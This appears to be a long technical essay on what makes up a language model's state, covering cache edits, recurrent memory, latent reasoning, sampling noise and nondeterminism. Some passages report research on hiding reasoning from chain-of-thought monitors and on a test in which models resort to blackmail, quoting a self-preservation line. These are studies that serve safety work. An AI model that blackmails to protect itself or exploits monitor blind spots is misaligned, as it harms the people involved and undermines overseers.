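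Whether any of this counts as introspection doesn't affect what the state is. The text was not the whole state, because two runs with the same text, weights and settings had different probabilities for the next token. To reproduce the injected run, an engineer would also need the steering vector, its strength, and the layers and positions where the researchers added it. This information fits in a small file, but the engineer couldn't tell from the transcript that it was missing.

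Lederman and Mahowald (2026) object to the stronger reading in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They argue that a recoverable concept shows that the effects of an injection persist in the cache, but the model may not recognize them as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

Lederman and Mahowald's own experiments suggest that models often notice an injection without knowing what it was. They tested 821 concepts on two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8 percent of those guesses were "apple". When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt instead of continuing it through the answer, Qwen reported an injection about as often. But for injections in the later layers, it named the right concept much less often. Even the reports of an injection need some caution,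 because at one layer and strength where detection looked strong, Qwen also said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

In a LessWrong post about *Latent Introspection*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues describe the cache as "a persistent hidden state within a conversation" and say that their results contradict the idea that language models keep no state between tokens. The results show that a model can use cached information that never appeared in its output, but not that an ordinary conversation holds anything that can't be recomputed from its text. They concede that a provider can recompute the cache without changing the next token. This isn't true of the edited runs, where recomputing the cache from the text would delete the injection.

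Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had used similar edits in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), in a test that didn't ask models about injections. He gave Claude models a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and wrote an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's reply. In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When he added the vector for "bread" to the activations before the word, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it.

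A model could answer such a question by rereading the text and working out what it would have said, or by consulting what it had computed just before the word. The edit changed only those earlier computations, so the change in the answers suggests that the model used the cached activations. Adding the vector after the word had no similar effect, which rules out a general tendency to favor anything related to bread. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, to make sure that the edit hadn't overwritten it. The result may still have a simpler explanation, which is that the vector made the earlier passage look as if it were about bread. The word would then seem to fit without the model consulting anything like a stored intention.

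In both studies, the model answers a question after earlier entries have been changed but the text has not. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured whether the model could report the change, while Lindsey measured whether the model relied on the changed entries for an ordinary judgement.

### Caches that no text produced

Training can produce a cache almost from scratch, whereas cache edits start from the cache of some text. *Cartridges* tunes a set of keys and values by gradient descent until a model that loads them answers questions about a long document much as it would with the document in its context. The trained cache is far smaller than the document's own cache, and its designer chooses the size. A log of the later conversation contains the questions and answers but not the document.

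The prompt-recovery search by Nikolaou and colleagues would find no text that produces a cache learned by gradient descent. Only a finite number of caches can come from text, and nothing constrains gradient descent to end at one of them.

Whether a trained cache belongs to the state depends on how people use it. If every conversation starts from the same cache, it belongs to the transition rule, like the weights. If the server loads a different cache for each customer, the cache is part of the state, and a log has to identify it. The log can record just the file name, as long as someone keeps the file.

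Other designs rewrite the cache during generation. In the Bottlenecked Transformer (2025), a second network revises stored keys and values between reasoning steps. An entry can then depend on tokens that came after it, which the causal mask normally prevents. An ordinary forward pass over the transcript therefore gives the wrong cache, and an engineer has to run the second network at the same points to get the right one. *IndexMem* (2026) compresses deleted entries into a fixed-size memory, which the model reads to make up for the lost attention. An engineer can again rebuild the state from the full transcript by replaying every write to the memory, but can't rebuild it from only the tokens still in the cache.

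### Designs with a state of their own

A recurrent network carries a fixed set of numbers from one token to the next and needs no growing cache. In its simplest form, a state-space model, which belongs to this family, updates its state h with each new input x by

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

where A and B are learned. If h is one number, A is 0.9 and B is 1, an input from 10 steps ago still counts for 35 percent of its original size. After 100 steps it counts for 0.003 percent. Mamba, the best-known recent model of this kind, adjusts how much it keeps according to the current token.

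The complete text and the starting value together determine a recurrent model's state. But the state is the same size after a million tokens as after ten, so many texts must lead to the same state, and nobody can recover the text from it. The parity machine is an extreme case because its state is only one bit. A recurrent state holds less than the full text but can hold more than any recent excerpt. In the recall experiments with dropped tokens, a recurrent system recalled 70 percent of facts at twice the window's length and 46 percent at eight times its length.

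Many recent models are hybrids. DeLise and Cromelin mention Nemotron-H, in which NVIDIA replaced most of the attention layers with Mamba layers. The state of such a model is the recurrent numbers plus the cache of the remaining attention layers, and resuming a run from a saved state requires both.

A recurrent state can also be kept outside an ordinary transformer. Haq (2026), in *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models*, froze GPT-2-small's weights and added a vector of 64 numbers that persists between turns. A small recurrent network updates the vector after each turn, and another small network uses it to adjust how GPT-2 processes its input on the next turn. In the most accurate of the similarly sized versions, the vector scales parts of an added weight matrix, so the model's effective weights change with the conversation and can no longer count as a fixed rule.

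Haq tested this on a puzzle with four turns. The first three gave clues about a hidden number, such as "My codeword is greater than 58", and the fourth asked for the number. GPT-2 received only the question as text, so it could get the clues only from the vector. It answered correctly 89.1 percent of the time, against 88.0 percent for a version trained with all the clues as text. Resetting the vector to zero reduced accuracy to 31.2 percent, and swapping in the vector from another conversation reduced it to 33.9 percent. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 34.4 percent.

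The puzzle requires little memory, because the hidden number was always one of the same four and so takes only two bits to specify. In Haq's other, harder task, the user stated a code word that the system had never seen in training and asked for it back one turn later. The three main versions ranked the right word first among 64 candidates between 36.5 and 44.8 percent of the time, but almost never produced it when they could choose any token. The version that read the text was right every time. A vector of 64 numbers has ample room for one word, so the difficulty is in learning to write the word into the vector and read it out again.

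For logging purposes, Haq's system resembles a sliding window. GPT-2 receives only the text "What is my code?" in the last turn, so predicting the answer also requires the three earlier turns, the added networks and the starting vector.

### Reasoning without tokens

In latent reasoning, a model uses its final vector as the next input, sometimes after a transformation, instead of picking a token. It repeats this several times before it begins to write. Coconut is a well-known example.

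A vector can hold far more information than a token. Llama-3.2-1B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token it picks carries at most 17 bits. Each of its vectors has 2,048 numbers, which at 16 bits each take up 32,768 bits, though the model may use only part of this capacity.

The transcript still determines the state if the latent steps involve no random draws, because rerunning the prompt produces the same vectors. But the transcript doesn't show the intermediate steps. When asked how long it takes to write three books of 400 pages at 20 pages a day, a model with explicit reasoning writes 3 × 400 = 1,200 and 1,200 / 20 = 60 before its answer, while a model that reasons in latent steps writes only "The answer is 60". Latent steps also add to what researchers call opaque serial depth, which is roughly how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing anything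 readable.

People who monitor models by reading their reasoning would lose that text. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) measured how much this matters for one behaviour, relying on a hint. The hint was a sentence added to the question, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think", and it always contained the correct answer. They counted a response as relying on the hint if the model gave the correct answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The monitor saw only the run with the hint.

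All four models started from Llama-3.2-1B. One answered directly, one wrote out its reasoning, and two reasoned in six latent vectors. One of these two used CODI, which trains the vectors only indirectly, and the other used SIM-CoT, which trains each vector to match one step of written reasoning. The researchers then trained all four models to exploit hints, until each got more than 90 percent of the questions right when given a hint. The tasks were school mathematics and multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

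The text monitors were language models trained to detect responses that relied on a hint. Some read only the visible output, and others also read the latent vectors, which the logit lens had turned into tokens. Another monitor was a probe, a small classifier that read the activations at the answer. The scores below are AUROC values, the probability that a monitor rates a random response that relied on the hint above a random one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. They are averages calculated from the results and changes that Ferreira and colleagues report for a second pair of datasets.

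| Model | Maths: visible text | Maths: latents as tokens | Maths: activations | Everyday: visible text | Everyday: latents as tokens | Everyday: activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.87 | – | 0.91 | 0.71 | – | 0.94 |
| Explicit | 0.92 | – | 0.91 | 0.68 | – | 0.81 |
| CODI | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

In mathematics, written reasoning helped show when the explicit model had relied on a hint, because the reasoning often contradicted the answer. The model's last calculation disagreed with its answer 79 percent of the time when it relied on a hint, compared with 4 percent otherwise. In one response, it calculated 80 and then answered 60. Turning the latent vectors into tokens recovered most of this advantage, since the tokens often included numbers from the calculation.

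The everyday questions allowed plausible reasons for almost any answer. Only 26 percent of the hint-reliant responses to these questions had a visible mismatch, against 7 percent of the others, and the written reasoning gave the monitor no advantage. To test whether the plausible reasons explained this, the researchers replaced the reasoning in the hint-reliant responses with reasoning from unrelated questions, and the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

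Monitors that saw only the answer still scored well above chance. The hints were always correct, so a right answer to a hard question is presumably suspicious in itself. Monitors would lose this clue if the hints were sometimes wrong.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the kind of access matter more than whether the reasoning is explicit or latent. Their results on unfamiliar questions only partly support this. On a second mathematics dataset, no score fell by more than 0.10. On a second set of everyday questions, scores fell by about 0.05 for the explicit model but by 0.14 to 0.25 for the two latent models. The probe on SIM-CoT fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing.

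The everyday questions may also be a poor test of latent reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing the latent vectors on such tasks didn't reduce accuracy, so the vectors may have contributed little to the answers. The mathematics results are more informative, but they come from a model with a billion weights, six latent steps and a behavior that the researchers trained into it. A larger model that reasoned through thousands of latent steps could be much harder to monitor.

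## Is the randomness in sampling part of the state?

Two copies of a model can have the same context, weights and temperature and still write different words, because the software picks each token at random. Whether the two copies are in the same state depends on whether one counts the randomness as part of the transition rule, the input or the state. All three descriptions can fit the same text generator, but they are useful for different questions.

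### Chance in the rule, the input or the state

Suppose the parity machine becomes unreliable, so that a 1 flips its state with probability 0.9 and leaves it unchanged with probability 0.1. One can describe it as a probabilistic automaton, a machine whose transition rule gives a probability for each possible next state. It still has only two states. Pakniyat describes language models this way, with the context as the state and the sampling as part of the transition rule.

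The machine becomes deterministic if it reads a random number between 0 and 1 along with each symbol, and flips its state on a 1 only if the number is below 0.9. Its state is still one bit, and the randomness is now part of the input. Levy and colleagues also treat the random seed as part of the input.

The numbers usually come from a pseudorandom generator, a program that computes each number from the one before. A toy generator could store a whole number x between 0 and 15 and replace it at each step with (5x + 3) mod 16. From a seed of 7 it produces 6, 1, 8, 11 and so on, and dividing by 16 turns these into fractions. Anyone who knows the seed and how many numbers the generator has produced can predict the rest. With this generator built in, the unreliable parity machine becomes deterministic and has 2 × 16 = 32 states.

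The probabilistic automaton is enough to work out how likely a model is to give a dangerous answer to some prompt. Working out what the model would have said to a different prompt with the same random draws requires treating the noise as a separate input. Predicting or repeating the exact words of one run requires a state that includes the seed and the random number generator's position.

Whether the generator is part of the state also affects what one can prove. If it is, the proof that greedy decoding must eventually cycle also covers sampling at any temperature, because there are finitely many combinations of context and generator state. With a generator of realistic size, the cycle would be too long for anyone to observe. If the generator is left out, the model is a probabilistic automaton, which is not guaranteed to cycle because one context can have many successors.

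### Separating the noise from the scores

The Gumbel-max trick samples a token while keeping the noise separate from the network's output. The software draws one noise number for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to that token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. It computes each noise number as −log(−log u), using a new u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are only three possible next tokens:

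| | "tea" | "coffee" | "water" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Noise | −0.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.7 | **2.1** | 0.5 |
| Total if the score of "tea" is 2.6 | **2.3** | 2.1 | 0.5 |

"Coffee" wins although "tea" has the higher score. If a change to the prompt raises the score of "tea" above 2.4 and the noise stays the same, "tea" wins.

The trick gives exactly the softmax probabilities. Noise of this kind falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Token i wins with a total of x if its own total is x and every other total is lower. Multiplying these probabilities together and adding up over all x gives

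∫ e^(zᵢ − x) exp(−S e^(−x)) dx = e^(zᵢ) / S

where zᵢ is the score of token i and S is the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all tokens. That is the softmax formula at temperature 1. In the example, the probabilities are 0.67 for "tea", 0.24 for "coffee" and 0.09 for "water".

### What the model would have written

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, use the trick to work out what a model would have said under different conditions. Once the noise is fixed, the prompt and the model determine the whole text, so one can change either, keep the noise, and compare the two texts. With fresh noise, some of the differences would be due to chance.

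Usually, though, only the text survives and nobody has saved the noise. Their algorithm draws noise that could have produced the text, one token at a time:

1. It draws the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log S, which is about 2.4 in the example.
2. It draws every other token's total from that token's own distribution, cut off at the winning total.
3. It subtracts the scores, which leaves the noise.

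If someone knows only that "coffee" was chosen, these steps might return the noise in the table or other noise that fits equally well. Across all the noise consistent with "coffee", raising the score of "tea" to 2.6 changes the word about 35 percent of the time. The answer to the counterfactual question is therefore a probability, unless the noise was recorded.

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to check whether changes to a model have side effects. One change was an edit to GPT2-XL's weights that made it place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They had the original model continue 500 openings of Wikipedia sentences, inferred the sampling noise, and replayed it through the edited model. Most of the sentences had nothing to do with the Louvre, so an edit without side effects should have left their continuations unchanged. But the two models' continuations differed by 10 to 15 percent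 in edit distance, which measures how many changes turn one text into the other. Steering the activations and training the model to follow instructions changed the text more.

They also replayed 75 texts that placed the Louvre in Paris. Of the new versions, 54.6 percent put it in Rome and 45.4 percent still put it in Paris. Some also changed other details. In one, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date from 1308 to 1108.

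Some of the measured side effects may come from the method. The algorithm assigns noise by position, so if the edited model inserts one extra token early on, every later token gets the noise originally used for the token after it. Even without such a shift, changing one token alters the context for all the tokens that follow.

More fundamentally, a model's probabilities don't determine the counterfactual. Suppose the software instead divides the range from 0 to 1 into three stretches, each as long as one token's probability, and picks the token whose stretch contains a single random number. If the number is 0.92, the software picks "water", whose stretch starts at 0.91. Once the score of "tea" rises to 2.6, the stretch for "coffee" runs from 0.78 to 0.94, so the software picks "coffee" for the same number. By contrast, with Gumbel noise, raising a token's score can only change the pick to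 that token. Yet each token is as likely under one method as under the other, both before and after the change. Ravfogel and colleagues justify using Gumbel noise partly by precedent, since it fits a model of human choice that the psychologist Thurstone proposed in 1927. For a running program with a known sampler, the right counterfactual is the one its own sampler would give.

*Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to essays written by students rather than by a language model. It infers noise that would have made a model produce a student's essay, changes the target score in the prompt, and replays the noise to get a similar essay of a different quality. The noise is used to keep the two essays alike and doesn't correspond to any actual random draw.

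### What a draw leaves behind

The software adds the noise after the network has computed its scores, and then adds only the winning token to the context. In the example, noise of 0, 2 and 0 would also have made "coffee" win, by 1.0 instead of 0.4. The next forward pass receives the same context in both cases and computes the same activations. The network could recompute from the earlier text that "coffee" had a probability of 24 percent, but it receives no information about the margin by which "coffee" won. A random choice can therefore affect later turns only through the tokens it produced.

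The context is enough to determine the probabilities of everything that follows, provided that each draw uses new noise. Sampling from GPT-2-small with Gumbel noise takes 50,257 random numbers per token, so after 100 tokens the random number generator has produced 5,025,700. If an engineer stops the run there and continues from the text with a new seed, the continuation will be drawn from the right probabilities but will probably have different words. To get the same words, the engineer also has to restore the generator's position.

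Restarting the generator from the original seed gives the next token the same noise as the first. If the sampler picked "coffee" the first time and the three scores happen to be the same again, it will certainly pick "coffee" again, although the model gives it a probability of only 24 percent. A developer who sends the same seed with every request could see a weaker form of this effect if the server restarts its generator each time. The context alone then gives the wrong probabilities, so the seed has to count as part of the state even for someone who only wants probabilities.

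### Why temperature zero can still vary

At temperature zero the software uses no random numbers, so a prompt should always get the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. Rounding is part of the reason, as it was when cached and recomputed runs disagreed. Those runs used two different programs, though, and it is less obvious why one program on one machine would add the same numbers in different orders.

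*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, rejects the common explanation that nondeterminism arises mainly because a graphics processor (GPU) finishes its parallel calculations in an unpredictable order. Its code multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and gets results that are identical to the last bit. A typical forward pass contains no operation whose result depends on which calculation finishes first.

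The main cause is that servers process many users' requests in batches. When a batch is large, each core of the GPU can compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. The server is deterministic if one counts all the requests it is handling as its input. But a single user can't see the other requests, so for that user the traffic on the server acts as another source of noise.

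This noise arises inside the network, unlike Gumbel noise, so it also slightly changes the cached keys and values. Two servers can therefore hold the same text but slightly different caches because one was busier.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different completions, which all agreed for the first 102 tokens. The researchers then rewrote the kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Only three kinds of operation needed this change: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention. With the new kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. The model runs somewhat slower with them because the software can no longer choose the fastest way to split up the work for each batch.

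Developers now also have to check this property in kernels that AI systems write. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) checks it by running an input alone and then in larger batches, and comparing the outputs for that input bit by bit.

The remedy doesn't guarantee the same result on a different type of GPU. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. With a common 16-bit format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME24 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups, or nearly three of the 30 problems. The length of its answers to the same problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning before its answers, the standard deviations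 were 1.7 points and 211 tokens.

In one of their examples, a run gave "know" 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent at the token where the answers diverged. In another run, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64. Such close probabilities are common in reasoning models, and a long text contains more of them. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on AIME24 disappeared, though small differences remained on other tests. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing the weights in 16 bits and doing the calculations in 32. This makes rounding differences much less likely to change which token is chosen, but unlike batch-invariant kernels it doesn't fix the order of addition. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) proposes a correction with less overhead for differences between number formats. It adds less than 4 percent to the response time for small batches but doesn't guarantee identical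 outputs either.

### One output is one draw

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against making inference deterministic, because researchers should study the whole spread of a model's outputs. They can still do this with a reproducible system by running the same prompt with 100 different seeds. The argument does apply to judging a model by a single output. If a context leads to a harmful action 1 percent of the time, one run will almost always miss it, and even 100 runs will miss it 37 percent of the time.

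Researchers can measure how much possible continuations vary by cutting a text off at some point and generating many new continuations from there. This works because earlier random choices affect the rest of the text only through the tokens they produced. Apart from rounding differences, a new continuation starts with the same probabilities as the original run did at that point.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this at each token of GPT-3.5's answers to questions from seven tasks. At each position, they also tried other tokens that the model gave a reasonable probability. In one answer about films, most continuations ended with the correct name, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, after which most ended with a wrong one, Mia Sara. Some of the tokens that mattered were punctuation marks or others that a reader would hardly suspect.

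Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied the method to reasoning text, using sentences rather than tokens. They chose ten mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence, they generated 100 continuations and compared the final answers when the model kept the sentence with the final answers when it wrote something with a different meaning. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt changed the answers more than sentences that did calculations.

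In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, but the right answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three bits. The share of continuations that reached 19 fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model started converting the number to decimal. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, did not reveal the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the calculation.

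Removing a sentence may have no effect if the model writes the same thing later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text. They studied a test scenario in which models resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. For each of four models, they took 20 texts that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

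The experiment by Macar and colleagues suggests that writing sentences about self-preservation contributes little to the blackmail. They conclude more broadly that self-preservation doesn't meaningfully drive it, but the prompt stays in the context throughout and could influence the decision without the model ever writing down a motive.

In another experiment, they tested whether a hint can influence an answer through reasoning that never mentions it. They found 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B choose the wrong answer more often. For each question, they took a reasoning text that followed the hint without mentioning it and cut it off after each sentence in turn. They put each partial text after the same question without the hint and generated 100 continuations. The reasoning text preserved the hint's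 influence after the hint was removed, and the model gave the hinted answer more often when they kept more of the text. This increase was usually gradual, with no sudden jump at any one sentence.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) define the state as the prompt plus all the reasoning steps so far. The value of a state is the probability that continuations from it end in a given answer, and they judge a step's importance by how much it changes this value. They object that the measure in *Thought Anchors* shows how much the answers change, but not whether they move toward or away from the final answer. They also object that shifts among irrelevant answers can raise the measure, and that when a model nearly always writes the same next sentence, there are few alternatives to compare it with.

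Du and colleagues generated 50 continuations at each step, which gives an estimate near 50 percent a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Comparing neighboring steps one pair at a time would therefore produce many false alarms, so they looked for lasting changes across many steps. They counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95 percent sure that it moved the value by more than 10 points. In solutions by Qwen3-1.7B without its long reasoning mode, only about 2 percent of steps were consequential. A step can be necessary without being consequential if the model would reliably have written it anyway.

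In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote, in similar words, that it might have made an error. The first time, this had no effect on the probability of its final answer. The second time, the model found a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52 to 94 percent. Other language models that read the solutions were poor at telling such steps apart. The best one without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training brought the score to roughly half of that maximum for solutions with wrong answers, but only to 10 to 20 percent for solutions with right ones.

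## When are two different contexts the same state?

Erickson reduced a machine for finding the substring 11 from fourteen states to three without changing any of its answers. A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode developed in the late 1950s determines how few states such a machine can have. Two input histories, x and x′, are equivalent if, for every continuation w, the machine accepts xw exactly when it accepts x′w. As Park and Choi restate the theorem, the groups of equivalent histories correspond one-to-one with the states of the smallest deterministic machine that gives the right answers, provided a finite machine can do so.

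Showing that two contexts lead to different states is much easier than showing that they lead to the same one. They differ if the model answers differently after the same continuation is added to both, and one such continuation is enough. Showing that the states are the same requires ruling out a difference for every continuation, and an experiment on a trained model can test only some of them.

### Three cups

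Cups A, B and C stand in a row. L swaps the left and middle cups, R swaps the middle and right cups, and O swaps the outer two. Here are three different histories:

- L, R: ABC → BAC → BCA
- O, L: ABC → CBA → BCA
- R, L, R, L: ABC → ACB → CAB → CBA → BCA

All three end in BCA, and adding the same swaps to each will always take them to the same order. Three cups have only six orders, so every sequence of swaps, however long, leads to one of six states. The 59,049 sequences of ten swaps lead to only three of the orders, 19,683 to each, and sequences with an odd number of swaps lead to the other three.

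The game still needs six states if the players can see only the label on the left cup. ABC and ACB both show A, but after L the first shows B and the second shows C. Comparing only the next output would therefore treat some histories as the same state even though their later outputs can differ. If the players only ask where cup A is, three states are enough, because the order of the other two cups never affects A's position.

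A user can also ask a chatbot "How many swaps did I make?", and the correct answer differs between the first and third histories. The chatbot's contexts reduce to six states only if every question is about the order of the cups.

### Histories with the same future

For a model that outputs probabilities, the equivalent of the Myhill–Nerode test compares distributions. In computational mechanics, a theory of prediction, two histories belong to the same "causal state" if they give the same probabilities for every possible future.

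*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the theory with a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. If an observer starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle and sees 01, the next digit must be the random one, because a random 0 would have been followed by another 0. That next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the one after it is certainly 0.

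If the first two digits are 10, either one is equally likely to be the random digit. The next digit is again 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the digit after that is 0 only a quarter of the time. So 01 and 10 give the same prediction for the next digit but belong to different causal states.

The observer's probabilities for the possible hidden states of the process make up a belief state. When a token x arrives, Bayes' rule updates the belief η to

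η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Here η is a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table giving the probability of moving from one hidden state to another while emitting x. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. Two histories that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for everything that follows. Predicting a process can take many more states than generating it, because an observer of a generator with three hidden states can pass through infinitely many beliefs.

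These are the states of an ideal observer of the data. A trained model may treat two histories as different states when the ideal observer would treat them as the same, or the reverse.

### Why exact sameness merges almost nothing

The key-value cache is enough to predict the model's future outputs. Pakniyat also calls it minimal, which would mean that it keeps only the distinctions needed for prediction. This is false for some weights. Suppose the output weights of every attention layer are zero. Each prediction then depends only on the latest token and its position, but the cache still stores different keys and values for different earlier tokens. So two histories can have different caches even when the model would make the same predictions after both, whatever tokens follow.

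In a trained model, requiring exactly equal probabilities would probably make nearly every text its own state. Different prompts almost surely produce different final activations, so their probabilities probably differ too, even if only in the last decimal places. Text and cache would then both count as minimal, but only because no contexts had been merged into a shared state.

Neither is minimal by any looser standard. Someone who has watched 100 swaps needs less than three bits of information to continue the cup game, while GPT-2-small's cache for 100 tokens holds 1.8 million numbers. Grouping contexts usefully requires ignoring some differences between them, and each way of doing this hides something.

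One can compare two contexts by looking only at the model's outputs, such as its answers under greedy decoding. This hides how close the decision was. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 51 percent in one context and 99 percent in the other, greedy decoding produces "yes" in both, but under sampling the model will answer "yes" much more often in the second.

With a tolerance, two contexts count as the same state if the model's probabilities after each differ by no more than a set amount. Suppose the model gives the same answer after three contexts with probabilities of 50, 54 and 58 percent, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The first context matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first doesn't match the third, so the tolerance doesn't divide the contexts into separate groups. Small differences can also accumulate. If each token is 1 percent more likely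 after one context than after another, a text of 100 tokens is about 2.7 times as likely. A tolerance of one percentage point would also treat a 0.1 percent chance of a harmful action as equal to a 0.9 percent chance.

*PrefixGuard* (2026), which predicts failures of AI agents, uses a statistical test instead of a fixed tolerance. It merges partial runs if their failure rates are similar and stay similar after each event that could come next in both. When there are few recorded runs, the test can miss even a large difference and merge partial runs that it would separate with more data.

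The remaining option is to compare contexts on a chosen set of tests. Park and Choi define sameness this way, as agreement on a chosen observation in every context within a chosen range. *Minimality of Random Moore Automata under Prefix-Dependent Congruences* (2026) similarly compares two states of an automaton only on the continuations that are admissible from them. This restriction is reasonable when no other continuations can occur, but users can type almost anything into a chatbot. Suppose one of two otherwise identical prompts contains the instruction "If I say heliotrope, answer in French". The model might respond identically to both contexts in thousands of tests, then respond differently the first time a user says "heliotrope".

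### Belief states inside a transformer

Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained only to predict the next token represents belief states. Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. A belief about which hidden state the process is in consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so we can plot it as a point in a triangle. Under the update rule, these points should form a fractal.

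The researchers recorded the 64 numbers in the final layer's residual stream for every input and fitted a linear regression from these numbers to the correct beliefs. The fitted points reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point at the center of the triangle, so the fractal was not simply a result of fitting a regression to many numbers.

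The result is less surprising than it looks, because in Mess3 the next-token probabilities determine the belief. Any network that predicts the next token well must therefore have much of this information in its last layer. The second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It was a harder test because many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next bit.

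In the network trained on this process, no single layer represented the beliefs well, but all the layers together did. Distances between the network's representations closely followed distances between the true beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. For distances between next-token predictions, the R² was 0.31. The network had therefore kept distinctions that don't affect the next token but do affect later ones, and a state has to include these distinctions.

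The processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Natural language would have far more possible hidden states than a residual stream has dimensions, so a network could hold such beliefs only in compressed form. The researchers didn't test whether the network computes each belief by updating the previous one. They report that Keenan Pepper found the same geometry in recurrent networks, and that Rick Goldstein set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it solved the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. A network may therefore have a belief state even if a linear regression doesn't find one.

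In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out that ordinary training doesn't force a transformer to gather everything it needs into the latest vector, because attention can look up earlier tokens again. They add a second training goal, in which a small network predicts the next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token. They prove that if training meets both goals perfectly, the vector is a belief state. One can read the next token's probabilities from it, update it with that token, and continue to the end of the text without the cache.

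### How models learn to track the cups

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on a version of the cup game. The models read 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and had to give the resulting order after each one. Five objects have 120 possible orders, and tracking their order is at least as hard as any task in a broad class that includes simulating finite automata. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, a small open-weight model.

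Each model learned one of two methods. The researchers found no evidence that any model used the more obvious method of updating the order after each rearrangement, as a person watching the cups would.

In the associative method, the first layer works out the combined effect of each pair of neighboring rearrangements, the next layer does the same for groups of four, and so on, so seven layers can cover 128 rearrangements. This works because grouping the steps differently doesn't change their combined effect.

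In the parity method, early layers compute whether the whole sequence amounts to an odd or an even number of swaps. With three cups, this reduces the possible orders from six to three. Later layers find the right order among these, again by combining neighboring stretches.

To tell the methods apart, the researchers changed the first rearrangement in a sequence and then, at one layer, restored the original activations from the start of the sequence up to some position. If this brought back the original answer, the restored part still held the information the model needed. In deeper layers, they had to restore exponentially longer stretches, as expected if the model uses the associative method. Probes could read the parity from intermediate layers in models that used the parity method, but only from the last layer or not at all in the others.

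The two methods should produce these patterns, but Li, Guo and Andreas note that the patterns don't prove a model follows either method exactly. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) shows that computing a state in stages can work in general. If one block of layers can track each part of a composite machine, a stack of such blocks can track the whole machine, with a lookup table between blocks to convert one block's results into the next block's input.

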